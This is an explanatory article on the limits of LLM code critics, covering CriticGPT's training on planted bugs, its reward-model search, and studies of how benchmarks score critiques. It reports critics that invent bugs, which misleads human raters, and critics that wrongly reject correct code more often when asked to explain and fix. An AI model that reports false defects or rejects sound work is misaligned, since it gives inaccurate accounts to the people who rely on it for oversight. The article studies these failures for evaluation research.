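# Limits of LLM code critics: short snippets, multi-file repositories, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs

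## What a code critic does and how its mistakes are counted

A code critic is a language model that reads code and writes down what is wrong with it. Software companies sell critics as review tools, and AI developers train them to check code that other models have written. Critics find many real bugs, but they also report bugs that do not exist, complain about trivial issues, and miss bugs whose evidence is spread across several places. Measuring how often they do each of these is itself a research problem, because someone has to decide which of a critic's complaints are right, and different ways of deciding can produce very different scores for the same output.

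Critics take over part of the work of code review. In code review, one programmer reads another's change before it enters the project and comments on it. The author then revises it, and they repeat the process until the change is ready. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers and divides the process into choosing which changes deserve attention, gathering background on them, reviewing them, assessing the feedback and revising the code. Research on language models has focused mostly on the reviewing step. Of the 31 datasets from the language-model era, 22 support some form of it, and only one treats understanding a change as a separate task.

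AI developers also want critics to help with supervision. They train chatbots partly on human ratings, which are only as good as the raters' ability to tell a sound answer from a broken one. OpenAI built its critic model CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), to help raters do this. Ordinary programming has a similar gap between code and review. In 2025 the number of proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub rose by 23% while review comments rose by 0.35%, according to figures cited in *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). Critics are meant to help people judge code that they cannot fully check themselves, so those people have little chance of noticing when the critic is wrong.

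### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest critics see one short piece of code. CriticGPT receives a user's question to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer, and returns a critique, which is a set of comments, each tied to a passage quoted from the answer. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave critics a plain-English requirement and one Python function, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the function meets the requirement. Two of their three prompts also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for corrected code as well. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave critics a hardware specification and one module in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The critic answers "correct" or "buggy", or abstains, and adds a short reason.

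Working programmers seldom review a function on its own. They keep a project's files together in a repository and propose changes to it through pull requests, which GitHub's *Pull requests* page defines as "proposals to merge code changes into a project". The reviewer reads the change as a diff, a listing of the lines that it removes and adds. Changed lines usually come in clumps, and GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for the standard diff program, calls each clump a hunk. Here is an invented diff with two hunks, from the website of a shop:

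```diff
 def last_orders(orders, n):
     """Return the n most recent orders, newest first."""
-    ranked = sorted(orders, key=order_date, reverse=True)
+    ranked = sorted(orders, key=order_date)
     return ranked[:n]
 ...
 def account_page(customer):
-    recent = last_orders(customer.orders, 5)
+    recent = last_orders(customer.orders, 10)
     return render(recent)
```

A minus sign marks a line that the change removes, and a plus sign marks a line that it adds. Unmarked lines are context, and the dots stand for unchanged code that is not shown. The second hunk is harmless and makes the customer's account page list ten orders instead of five. The first hunk contains a bug. Without `reverse=True`, the list is sorted from oldest to newest, so the function returns the `n` oldest orders instead of the `n` newest, which its description specifies.

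A careful reader can catch that from the diff alone. Other bugs depend on code outside the listing, such as whether another file also calls `last_orders`, or what `order_date` returns for an order that has no date yet. This is the argument for review agents, which are critics that can open files, search the repository and sometimes run code before they comment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the diff, the title and description of the pull request, and a snapshot of the whole repository from before the change. Without being told that the change contained a bug, the agent explored the snapshot in a sandbox and wrote a list of findings, most severe first.

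### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a critic reads the shop's diff and remarks only that ten orders may make for a long page. It has missed the bug.

Suppose instead the critic warns that `last_orders` will crash for a customer with fewer than `n` orders. An experienced reviewer might plausibly say this, but it is false, because taking a slice of the first ten items of a three-item list in Python returns all three. The warning is a hallucinated bug, a reported defect that the code does not have. To refute it, a reader must know this detail of Python or run the code.

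A comment that `n` would be clearer as `limit` is a nitpick. It may well be true, but the code's author has no good reason to act on it. Nitpicks are harder to classify than hallucinated bugs because some teams have rules about details that others consider trivial.

Finally, the critic might write that the function returns the oldest orders because `ranked[:n]` takes the wrong end of the list, and propose `ranked[-n:]`. The symptom is real, but the defect is on a different line. The proposed edit would fetch the right orders but list them oldest first, so the function would still not return what it should. Identifying the lines, functions or files where a defect lies is called localisation, and a critic can get this wrong even when it correctly reports that something is broken.

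One critique can contain several of these failures and also identify a real bug, so it is hard to grade with a single score. McAleese and colleagues ask readers to compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that raises two quibbles and says nothing false. They therefore had human raters score thoroughness and spurious complaints separately.

When only the verdict is counted, a critic that calls buggy code "buggy" scores a success even if its reason is a hallucinated bug. Mahmud checked the stated reasons behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse than this average. It called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

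### Recall, precision and the two wrong verdicts

For critics that write comments, the usual measures are recall and precision. For example, a critic might write eight comments on a larger pull request with five reference bugs, meaning defects the researchers know about in advance. Three of the comments each describe a different reference bug. Recall is the share of known bugs that the critic reported, 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of its comments that count as correct, 3 of 8, or 37.5%. Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of the two, here 46%. Neither recall nor precision means much alone, because a critic can raise its recall by commenting on everything and its precision by commenting only when it is sure.

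A critic that returns verdicts can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a correct program (false rejection) or accepting a buggy one (false acceptance). If a critic reviews 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, and rejects 9 of the buggy ones and 18 of the correct ones, its false acceptance rate is 10% (1 of 10 buggy programs) and its false rejection rate is 20% (18 of 90 correct programs).

At those error rates, only 9 of the critic's 27 rejections are correct. That proportion depends heavily on how many programs are buggy. If 50 of the 100 programs were buggy, 45 of 55 rejections would be correct at the same error rates. Jin and Chen and Mahmud both use matched pairs, with one correct and one buggy program for each task, so half of their programs are buggy. A rejection from the same critic would be much less reliable in a code base where most submissions work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes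 Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) accounts for this by restating results per 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy.

Papers on code critics use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Jin and Chen treat "yes, this code meets the requirement" as the positive answer, so rejecting correct code is a false negative and accepting buggy code is a false positive. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive class, which swaps the two terms. To avoid this ambiguity, the following sections describe verdicts only as "false rejection" (rejecting correct code) and "false acceptance" (accepting buggy code).

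### Three ways to decide that a comment is right

All these figures rest on someone's decision about which comments are correct. Researchers mostly make it by one of three standards.

The first way to judge a critic's comment is to check whether it describes a defect that the researchers already know is there. Some researchers plant the defects themselves. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, put 150 errors into 30 samples of code, tutorials and scripts and counted how many the critics reported. Others take bugs from a project's past. Yang and colleagues collected defects that human reviewers had caught before a change was merged, and defects found afterwards, which they traced back to the pull request that introduced them. Three LLM judges, language models that score another model's critique, voted on whether each finding matched the bug. The researchers also checked 40 of the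 collected bugs by hand and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have found.

Planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on how they were made. Mahmud tested twelve critics on 42 hardware designs. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 trials, but missed an artificial bug that changed a single operator in only 9 of 504. A swapped operator stands out more than a natural bug in code that a model wrote to look right. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors tested each planted bug against an existing critic to keep it subtle, and these bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones.

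A list of known bugs may also omit real bugs elsewhere in the code. If a critic finds a genuine error outside the planted list, Song's rules count it as a false positive. Yang and colleagues avoid this by measuring only recall, as the share of bugs that appear among an agent's first few findings. Their scores therefore give little information about how many of the other findings are false.

The second standard is agreement with human reviewers. Researchers take a finished pull request, collect the comments reviewers made at the time, and credit the critic for raising the same points. The first difficulty is deciding whether two comments make the same point. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, give a case in which a human reviewer and the coding tool Codex both pointed out that a function would crash on the input `[1]`. BLEU, a standard measure of shared word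 sequences, gave the two comments a similarity score of zero. Checking only whether both comments point to the same line can credit comments that don't match, since two people can complain about different things on one line. The same-line rule would also give the critic that blamed the slice in the shop's code no credit for noticing the symptom.

Human reviews are a poor answer key for scoring a code critic. Some of their comments are nitpicks, which a critic gets credit for reproducing, but the bigger problem is that they leave out many valid issues. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 200 pull requests whose original reviews yielded 391 issues. They then had six language models review the same changes and 80 software engineers check the output, which brought the total to 1,505. About three quarters of the final list were therefore issues that the engineers accepted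 as valid but the original reviews had not included. A study that relied on those reviews alone would have counted a critic's report of any of these issues as an error. Even the longer list omits any bug that neither the reviewers nor the six models noticed.

Lists that experts compile with more care have the same weakness. CodeReviewBench includes a set of 50 pull requests with 136 expert-labelled issues, on which Zhang and colleagues ran 20 commercial tools. They found 41 concerns that at least three unrelated tools had raised and the experts' list lacked. Agreement among tools is weak evidence, since models with similar training may make similar mistakes, but on inspection many of the most common ones were real, among them an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. (Most of the researchers work for the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for vendors whose tools it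 ranks.)

Suppose the pull request in the earlier count really had ten bugs, of which the researchers knew five, and two of the critic's five "wrong" comments described real bugs missing from the list. The critic's true precision is then 5 of 8, or 62.5%, where the study reports 37.5%. Its true recall is 5 of 10, or 50%, where the study reports 60%. Crediting valid but unlisted finds can only raise precision, but it can raise or lower recall. If those two bugs had been the only ones missing from the list, true recall would have been 5 of 7, or about 71%. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores review agents on recall, the share of reference comments that an agent recovers. Precision measured against the same list would count every unmatched comment as an error, even if it was valid.

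The third standard replaces the reader's judgment with an executable test, a small program that passes or fails. In c-CRAB, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, each test comes from a human review comment. It fails on the code as submitted and passes once someone has fixed what the comment raised. The critic writes its critique, a separate coding agent revises the code in response, and the test runs on the result. A pass means that the critique led to the repair. The researchers removed every case that the agent could not fix even when given the human comment, so that a failure would be due to the critique and not the agent.

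Tests give the same answer every time, but they can be too narrow. Of c-CRAB's 234 tests, 192 check the text of the code under review for an expected change without running it. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a database field that held at most 200 characters and asked for a `TextField`, a type without that limit. Claude Code objected to the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. The test looked for the word `TextField`, so the critique failed. The researchers defend this result, arguing that only the human's fix solves the problem. That is a reasonable view of the fix, but the score is wrong as a measure of whether the critic saw the defect.

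Tests can also be too lax, which matters most when researchers use them to label programs as correct. Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's study and found that for one large set of exercises, the released checking code defined its tests but never called them. After Farrag replaced or repaired the tests, counterexamples still exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed as correct. If a critic had rejected one of those programs for its actual defect, that would have been counted as a false rejection.

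## CriticGPT: a critic trained on short answers

In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. McAleese and colleagues reported that it caught more planted bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review code. They also acknowledged that it had been trained only on short snippets and still often invented bugs, and that they had not investigated bugs spread over many lines.

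CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later repository reviewer, wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its training and grading are still worth following in detail because they show where some of the limits of LLM code critics came from.

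### An earlier experiment with summaries

OpenAI had tried the idea on prose first. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They used supervised fine-tuning, training the models to imitate critiques that people had written. They then asked people to look for flaws in summaries, with or without the help of eight model-written critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately added and tried to hide. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The help did not seem to make readers much less accurate. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers' critiques.

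The summary critic had to produce a critique whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the summary was perfect. A separate score estimated whether the summary had any flaws, so that a user could decide whether to ask. Saunders and colleagues conceded that some of the flaws people reported with the critic's help were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky", and that a misleading critique of a good summary might look just like a good critique of a poor one. There was no way to determine which of the two a critique was. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is easier to check whether a reported problem is real.

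The 2022 study also found that its models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, which suggested that they had knowledge they left out of their critiques. McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code by training classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's prediction was therefore a poor guide to what a critic could find, and McAleese and colleagues did not pursue the question further.

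### Training on planted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it also used for ChatGPT. People compare several of a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. McAleese and colleagues added a step before these, which they called tampering.

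In tampering, a contractor edits the code in a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle bug. For example, they might delete `reverse=True` from the shop's sorting line, since the code would still run and return a list of orders. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review, then runs an existing critic on the altered code. The critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the models to find. They updated the critic used for this check twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

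The same contractor next compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The form asks for ratings from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether the critique points out the planted bug
- whether it misses any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contains at least one nitpick
- whether it contains at least one "fake problem", the form's name for a hallucinated bug
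- how concise it is
- how good it is overall, relative to the other three

Contractors tended to overrate their own explanations, compared with the scores that other people gave them, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

The reward model learns to predict the overall ranking. In the last stage of training, the critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic to raise those scores. Nobody checks at this stage whether each comment is true, so whether the critic learns to avoid inventing bugs depends on how reliably contractors noticed invented bugs when they made the rankings.

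Contractors were probably better at noticing whether a critique had found the planted bug, which was the main reason for planting bugs. McAleese and colleagues expected contractors to have trouble checking obscure claims and spotting what a critique had left out, and many ordinary answers contain no serious bug. With a known bug, the rater only has to decide whether the critique found it, and the answer is fairly clear. Contractors agreed with one another more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers without a reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better.

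Critics trained without tampered code did much worse on both natural and planted bugs. GPT-4, rather than people, graded that test. The same agreement figures mean that the study's measurements of caught bugs are more reliable than its measurements of nitpicks.

### Short answers, all of them buggy

The code came from questions and answers that OpenAI already used to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. If ChatGPT had split a program into two blocks, the critic saw only the larger one. It could not open other files or search a project.

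The answers used to train CriticGPT were short. McAleese and colleagues report that unmodified answers averaged 313 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and tampered ones 396, and that 95% of the tampered answers had 660 tokens or fewer. At roughly ten tokens per line of Python, a typical answer was about 30 to 40 lines and a long one about 66. Dividing the reported token totals by the averages gives about 5,700 unmodified answers and 7,300 tampered ones. By this count, tampered answers made up about 56% of the total, although the researchers describe tampered code as the large majority of their training data.

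CriticGPT was tested on two sets of code with known bugs. The first contained answers held back from training, in which bugs had been deliberately planted. The second contained answers in which ChatGPT had made the mistake itself, and a contractor had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These natural bugs are better evidence about the mistakes models make. But a person had already caught each of them, which selects for bugs people can see, and they were less severe on average than the planted ones. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and closely resembled the critic's training data.

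That resemblance matters for the headline results. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, said in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the test for planted bugs drew on the same distribution as the training, so "of course, they're gonna do well".

### What the 63% refers to

The study's best-known result is that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on natural bugs. In the abstract, McAleese and colleagues say that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while OpenAI's announcement of the system, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), compares them with ChatGPT's critiques. Both are correct. An appendix to the study lists the two comparisons separately, and the results are almost the same.

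| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these. All three results would still be clearly above an even split, but there is no good evidence here that CriticGPT alone wrote better critiques than a contractor using it.

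The last row also explains a claim in OpenAI's post that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is how often their written critiques were preferred to those of unassisted people. It does not mean that assisted people reached the right verdict on the code 60% of the time, or found 60% more bugs.

The preference for model critiques over human ones was much stronger on planted bugs, at more than 80%. This may be partly because the natural bugs were easier for people, which left a critic less room to do better, and partly because the critic had trained on bugs like the planted ones. The two test sets differ in both respects, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much each contributed.

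### Bugs caught, and doubts about "flawless" answers

CriticGPT and suitably prompted ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes, which they rank in this order: people wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. They add that some other people could surely have beaten the models.

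Shorter reviews come first in that ranking, so some of the models' lead probably comes from writing more. The catches are still useful, because someone who has to rate the code is better off knowing about a serious bug. But the comparison is incomplete without a count of the false alarms.

The researchers roughly extrapolate that, without the critic training, GPT-4 would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match the critic at finding planted bugs. This estimate applies only to the kind of bugs that the critic trained on.

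The critic also reviewed ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

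The critic evidently found mistakes that the first raters had missed, hundreds of them by the researchers' count. But comparing 24% with 6% does not measure how much better people became at rating, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged as suspicious, while the 6% comes from answers nobody had filtered this way. If the critic had flagged half of the answers, 24% of those would be 12% of the whole, which is twice the unassisted rate rather than four times. The reviewers might also have believed some false critiques. In the other 76% of cases, the critic's complaint did not change the rating much, but we can't tell from the figures how many of those complaints were invented and how many were trivial or minor.

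A less cited experiment used an objective answer key. The researchers took difficult competitive programming problems and collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative", while Leike called them a "resounding 'maybe'" in the talk, because accuracy was somewhat higher with the critic but within the noise. The critic was an early version, and the test put it at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic got one attempt to say what was wrong with the failed ones.

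This experiment comes closest to how OpenAI wanted to use critics. In the rest of the study, McAleese and colleagues assume that raters who see more bugs will give better ratings, and that better ratings will produce a better model. They say they lacked the resources to test the whole chain.

### Nitpicks, inventions and the people who filter them

Models produced nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than human reviewers did, though CriticGPT produced substantially fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone, but more than reviewers who worked without it.

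The study includes sample critiques that mix these faults with real discoveries. In one, a user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a similarly named folder could get round the check, since the path `/safedir-old/secrets.txt` starts with the same text. It also flagged that the code opens the file in read mode, which might not suit people who wanted to write to it. The researchers describe the critique as finding a security hole but overstating the other problems.

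Another sample concerns a short program to encrypt and decrypt text. The researchers say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on it is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The most likely candidate is the claim that the preferred import name for `pycryptodome`, a Python library, is `Cryptodome`. The library installs itself as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. The same comment is right, however, that the name `Crypto` can clash with an older library that also uses it. A second comment correctly points out that the program discards the tag it would need to detect altered messages. Judging these comments requires knowledge of the libraries, which the contractors sometimes lacked.

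In the experiments with human-machine teams, contractors started from a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote them or added their own. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors therefore mostly acted as a filter, removing enough false and trivial comments to give a better combination of coverage and accuracy than the researchers could get from any model alone.

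OpenAI acknowledges in its post that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that CriticGPT hallucinated. Trainers working without CriticGPT can still miss bugs, but its hallucinations would not mislead them.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

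An invented example shows why these go together. Suppose a critic suspects five bugs in a program, and the chances that they are real are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If it reports only the two most likely, it will report an average of 1.6 real bugs and 0.4 false ones, so 80% of its comments will be right. Reporting all five raises those averages to 2.3 real bugs and 2.7 false ones, and the share of correct comments drops to 46%.

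The study's way of counting false alarms makes the effect look steeper, because raters said whether a critique contained *at least one* fake problem. If the suspicions are independent, the chance of containing at least one false claim is 37% for the short critique (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) and more than 99% for the long one. A critique with one fake problem should get the same answer as a critique with three, so the hallucination rate per critique is not the share of comments that are false.

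A critic could escape the dilemma by getting better at distinguishing real bugs from false suspicions, and training partly achieved this. McAleese and colleagues trained a second version of ChatGPT with an amount of data and computation closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT beat it on both coverage and accuracy. Training also made CriticGPT more cautious than the full production version of ChatGPT. Without the search procedure described next, it made fewer spurious claims about natural bugs but could also be less comprehensive.

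### Force Sampling Beam Search

To control the trade-off without retraining the critic, the researchers wrote a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It generates many critiques of the same code and picks one based on the reward model's score and the number of comments.

The procedure exploits the way CriticGPT ties its comments to quoted passages, which the researchers call highlights:

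1. The program inserts the characters that open a quotation, so that the critic has to select a passage and comment on it. It samples 4 continuations.
2. The reward model scores the 4 critiques, and the program keeps the best 2.
3. The program removes the marker that ends each of these critiques, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. It opens a new quotation, and the critic writes 4 continuations of each critique, 8 in all. The program again keeps the best 2.
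4. It repeats this until it has completed 4 rounds.

The first round yields 4 critiques and each of the other three yields 8, which makes 28. In general, with *n* continuations, *k* critiques kept and *d* rounds, the number is *n* × [*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1], or 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. The program then goes back over all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, and chooses the critique with the highest value of

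```text
rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights
```

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages. The user sets `LENGTH_MODIFIER` to the amount of `rm_score` they will give up for one more highlight.

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and 2 highlights, and another has a reward of 0.4 and 5 highlights. With the modifier at 0.1, the short critique scores 1.2 and the long one 0.9. At 0.2 both score 1.4, and at 0.3 the long critique leads by 1.9 to 1.6. They tie where the modifier equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in highlights, 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. A user who raises the modifier accepts a lower score from the reward model in exchange for more highlights.

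McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT produced an average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their results means the setting with 4. Critiques at higher settings covered more of the serious problems but also contained more spurious claims. The same search, with the same reward model, made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached the accuracy of CriticGPT's at its lower settings. The search works best with a critic that already generates good candidates.

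The reward model is the weak point of the procedure. It was trained on contractors' overall rankings and does not run the code or look anything up. If a false claim seemed plausible to the contractors, the reward model may also give high scores to critiques that contain it, and then searching through 28 critiques will not remove the claim.

The procedure also doesn't determine which setting a user should choose. For training ChatGPT, the right balance depends on whether missed bugs or false alarms damage the ratings more. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a full set of ratings and train a model for each setting, which the researchers considered too expensive. The best balance for training might not suit programmers anyway, since a paid rater has fifty minutes to check four comments and a programmer trying to merge a change may have less time.

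### Why bugs in one place had an advantage

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the code snippets were "typically quite short", with no support for multiple files or for navigating a repository. CriticGPT's rates of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs were lower than ChatGPT's but "still quite high" in absolute terms. The study did not investigate complex bugs, which in real programs can involve many lines and be hard to locate or explain. In its post, OpenAI says the work focused on errors "that can be pointed out in one place".

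Besides the short code, the format of a critique also favors local bugs, because each comment is attached to a quoted passage. Suppose one function stores prices in cents and another, twenty lines later, prints them as dollars. Either function could be correct in a different program. To report the bug, the critic has to quote one function and explain how it conflicts with the other, or quote both and comment twice. The format allows this, but it makes a wrong line easier to report than a conflict between lines. The search also favors local bugs, because two unrelated comments about two lines earn the length bonus twice, while one comment that connects distant lines earns it once.

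Planting bugs probably pushed in this direction as well. A contractor who has to break a working program, describe the bug and check that a critic can miss it will often find it easiest to change one thing. Related work on creating bugs to train AI programmers provides some evidence. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent create bugs in real repositories by two methods. When told to introduce a bug on purpose, the agent changed 1.3 files on average. When told to add a feature, it changed an average of 4.2 files in the cases where the new code broke an existing test, which were the only ones kept.

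That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the 4.2 files include everything the agent changed for the feature, even changes unrelated to the failure. It also concerns an AI agent rather than OpenAI's contractors. Real bugs are often local too. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real repair tasks, the average fix changes 1.2 files. A test made of planted local bugs is therefore fairly realistic for most of the bugs in such collections, but it gives no information about the rest.

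CriticGPT's results offer more direct evidence that the choice of planted bugs shaped which errors it reported. The version without search did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs. They do not say that scattered bugs were among the omitted types, but a critic that sees few such bugs in training is less likely to learn to report them.

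*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later replaced human ratings with a reward for feedback that led another model to correct its code. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) moved to full repositories, using small trained critics to guide coding agents through the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The critics raised six agents' solve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These gains show that a critic's advice can be useful on code much larger than a 40-line snippet. They are less informative about hallucinated bugs, because a false comment lowers the score only if it stops the agent from solving the task.

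The 2024 study has another gap, which it does not list among its limits. Measuring how often a critic reports bugs in working programs requires correct programs, but every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug. The default version of CriticGPT could hardly have reported a clean result anyway, because its search forces it to quote and comment on at least one passage.

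## Correct short functions rejected as wrong

Jin and Chen's matched pairs include correct programs, which CriticGPT's two main test sets lacked. Each function solves a small, self-contained programming exercise, so not having access to other files can't explain why a critic reports a bug in a correct version.

The pairs came from three collections: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and 40 from QuixBugs, a set of algorithm problems with known defects. Jin and Chen tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The critics had to judge the code without running it.

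### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen compared their verdict-only prompt with the two longer ones to test whether a critic judges more carefully when it has to justify its verdict. Under the longest prompt, the critic has to give the explanation and the corrected code only if its answer is NO.

The critics became stricter when the prompts asked them to do more. By Farrag's averages of the published results, they rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, about 51% when they also had to explain, and 60.7% when they had to explain and fix. False acceptance dropped from 11.5% to 7.9%, a much smaller change. The effect varied widely between models. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, while Claude's rose from 58.5% to 62.3%.

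The critic writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't have affected the verdict. The form of the request is a more likely cause. Only a NO leads to further work, which may suggest to the model that NO is the expected answer.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that critics gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the critic broadly claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. Critics added a requirement that the exercise did not contain in 14.1%, alleged a boundary error (such as `<` where `<=` belonged) in 13.2%, and misread what the exercise required in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so if the programs really were correct, most of these rejections rested on hallucinated bugs rather than nitpicks.

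*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, tested two prompts without a repair step. With one of them, the critic summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and then compares the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of HumanEval's correct solutions with this prompt, up from 52.4% with the verdict-only prompt, but Gemini's acceptance rate on MBPP fell slightly. The paper measured these rates only on correct code, so a prompt that led a critic to accept everything would have scored 100%.

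### The same programs, with current models

In November 2026 Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Several of them have stronger models in the same family, so these results do not show how the best available critics perform. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises and scored the answers in three ways.

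| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop between the first two rows came from changing both the critics and how they were run. The newer models rejected about a third as many programs, but Farrag also used different sampling settings and a different system prompt, so we can't credit the whole drop to better models. The results in the lower two rows come mostly from better labels, though they also include the Java programs and use a stricter method of reading verdicts from the answers.

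The longer prompt still had an effect, but a smaller one. On the audited labels, all six critics rejected more programs when they had to explain and fix, with an average rise of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7). Before the main run, Farrag had chosen five points as the smallest rise that would justify switching prompts, and the interval includes values above and below that threshold. On the adjudicated labels, the rise was 2.2 points, clearly below the threshold. The two studies agree more closely in relative terms, since the longest prompt led to about one and a half times as many false rejections in both.

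Even with the longest prompt and the audited labels, critics differed widely. GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the supposedly correct programs, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%.

### Defects in the answer key

Other researchers had already found faults in these exercises. *MHPP* (2024) attributed 18.8% of the GPT-4 errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions, missing constraints or wrong tests in the exercises themselves. Farrag's audit showed how much such faults matter when a critic's rejections are counted as errors.

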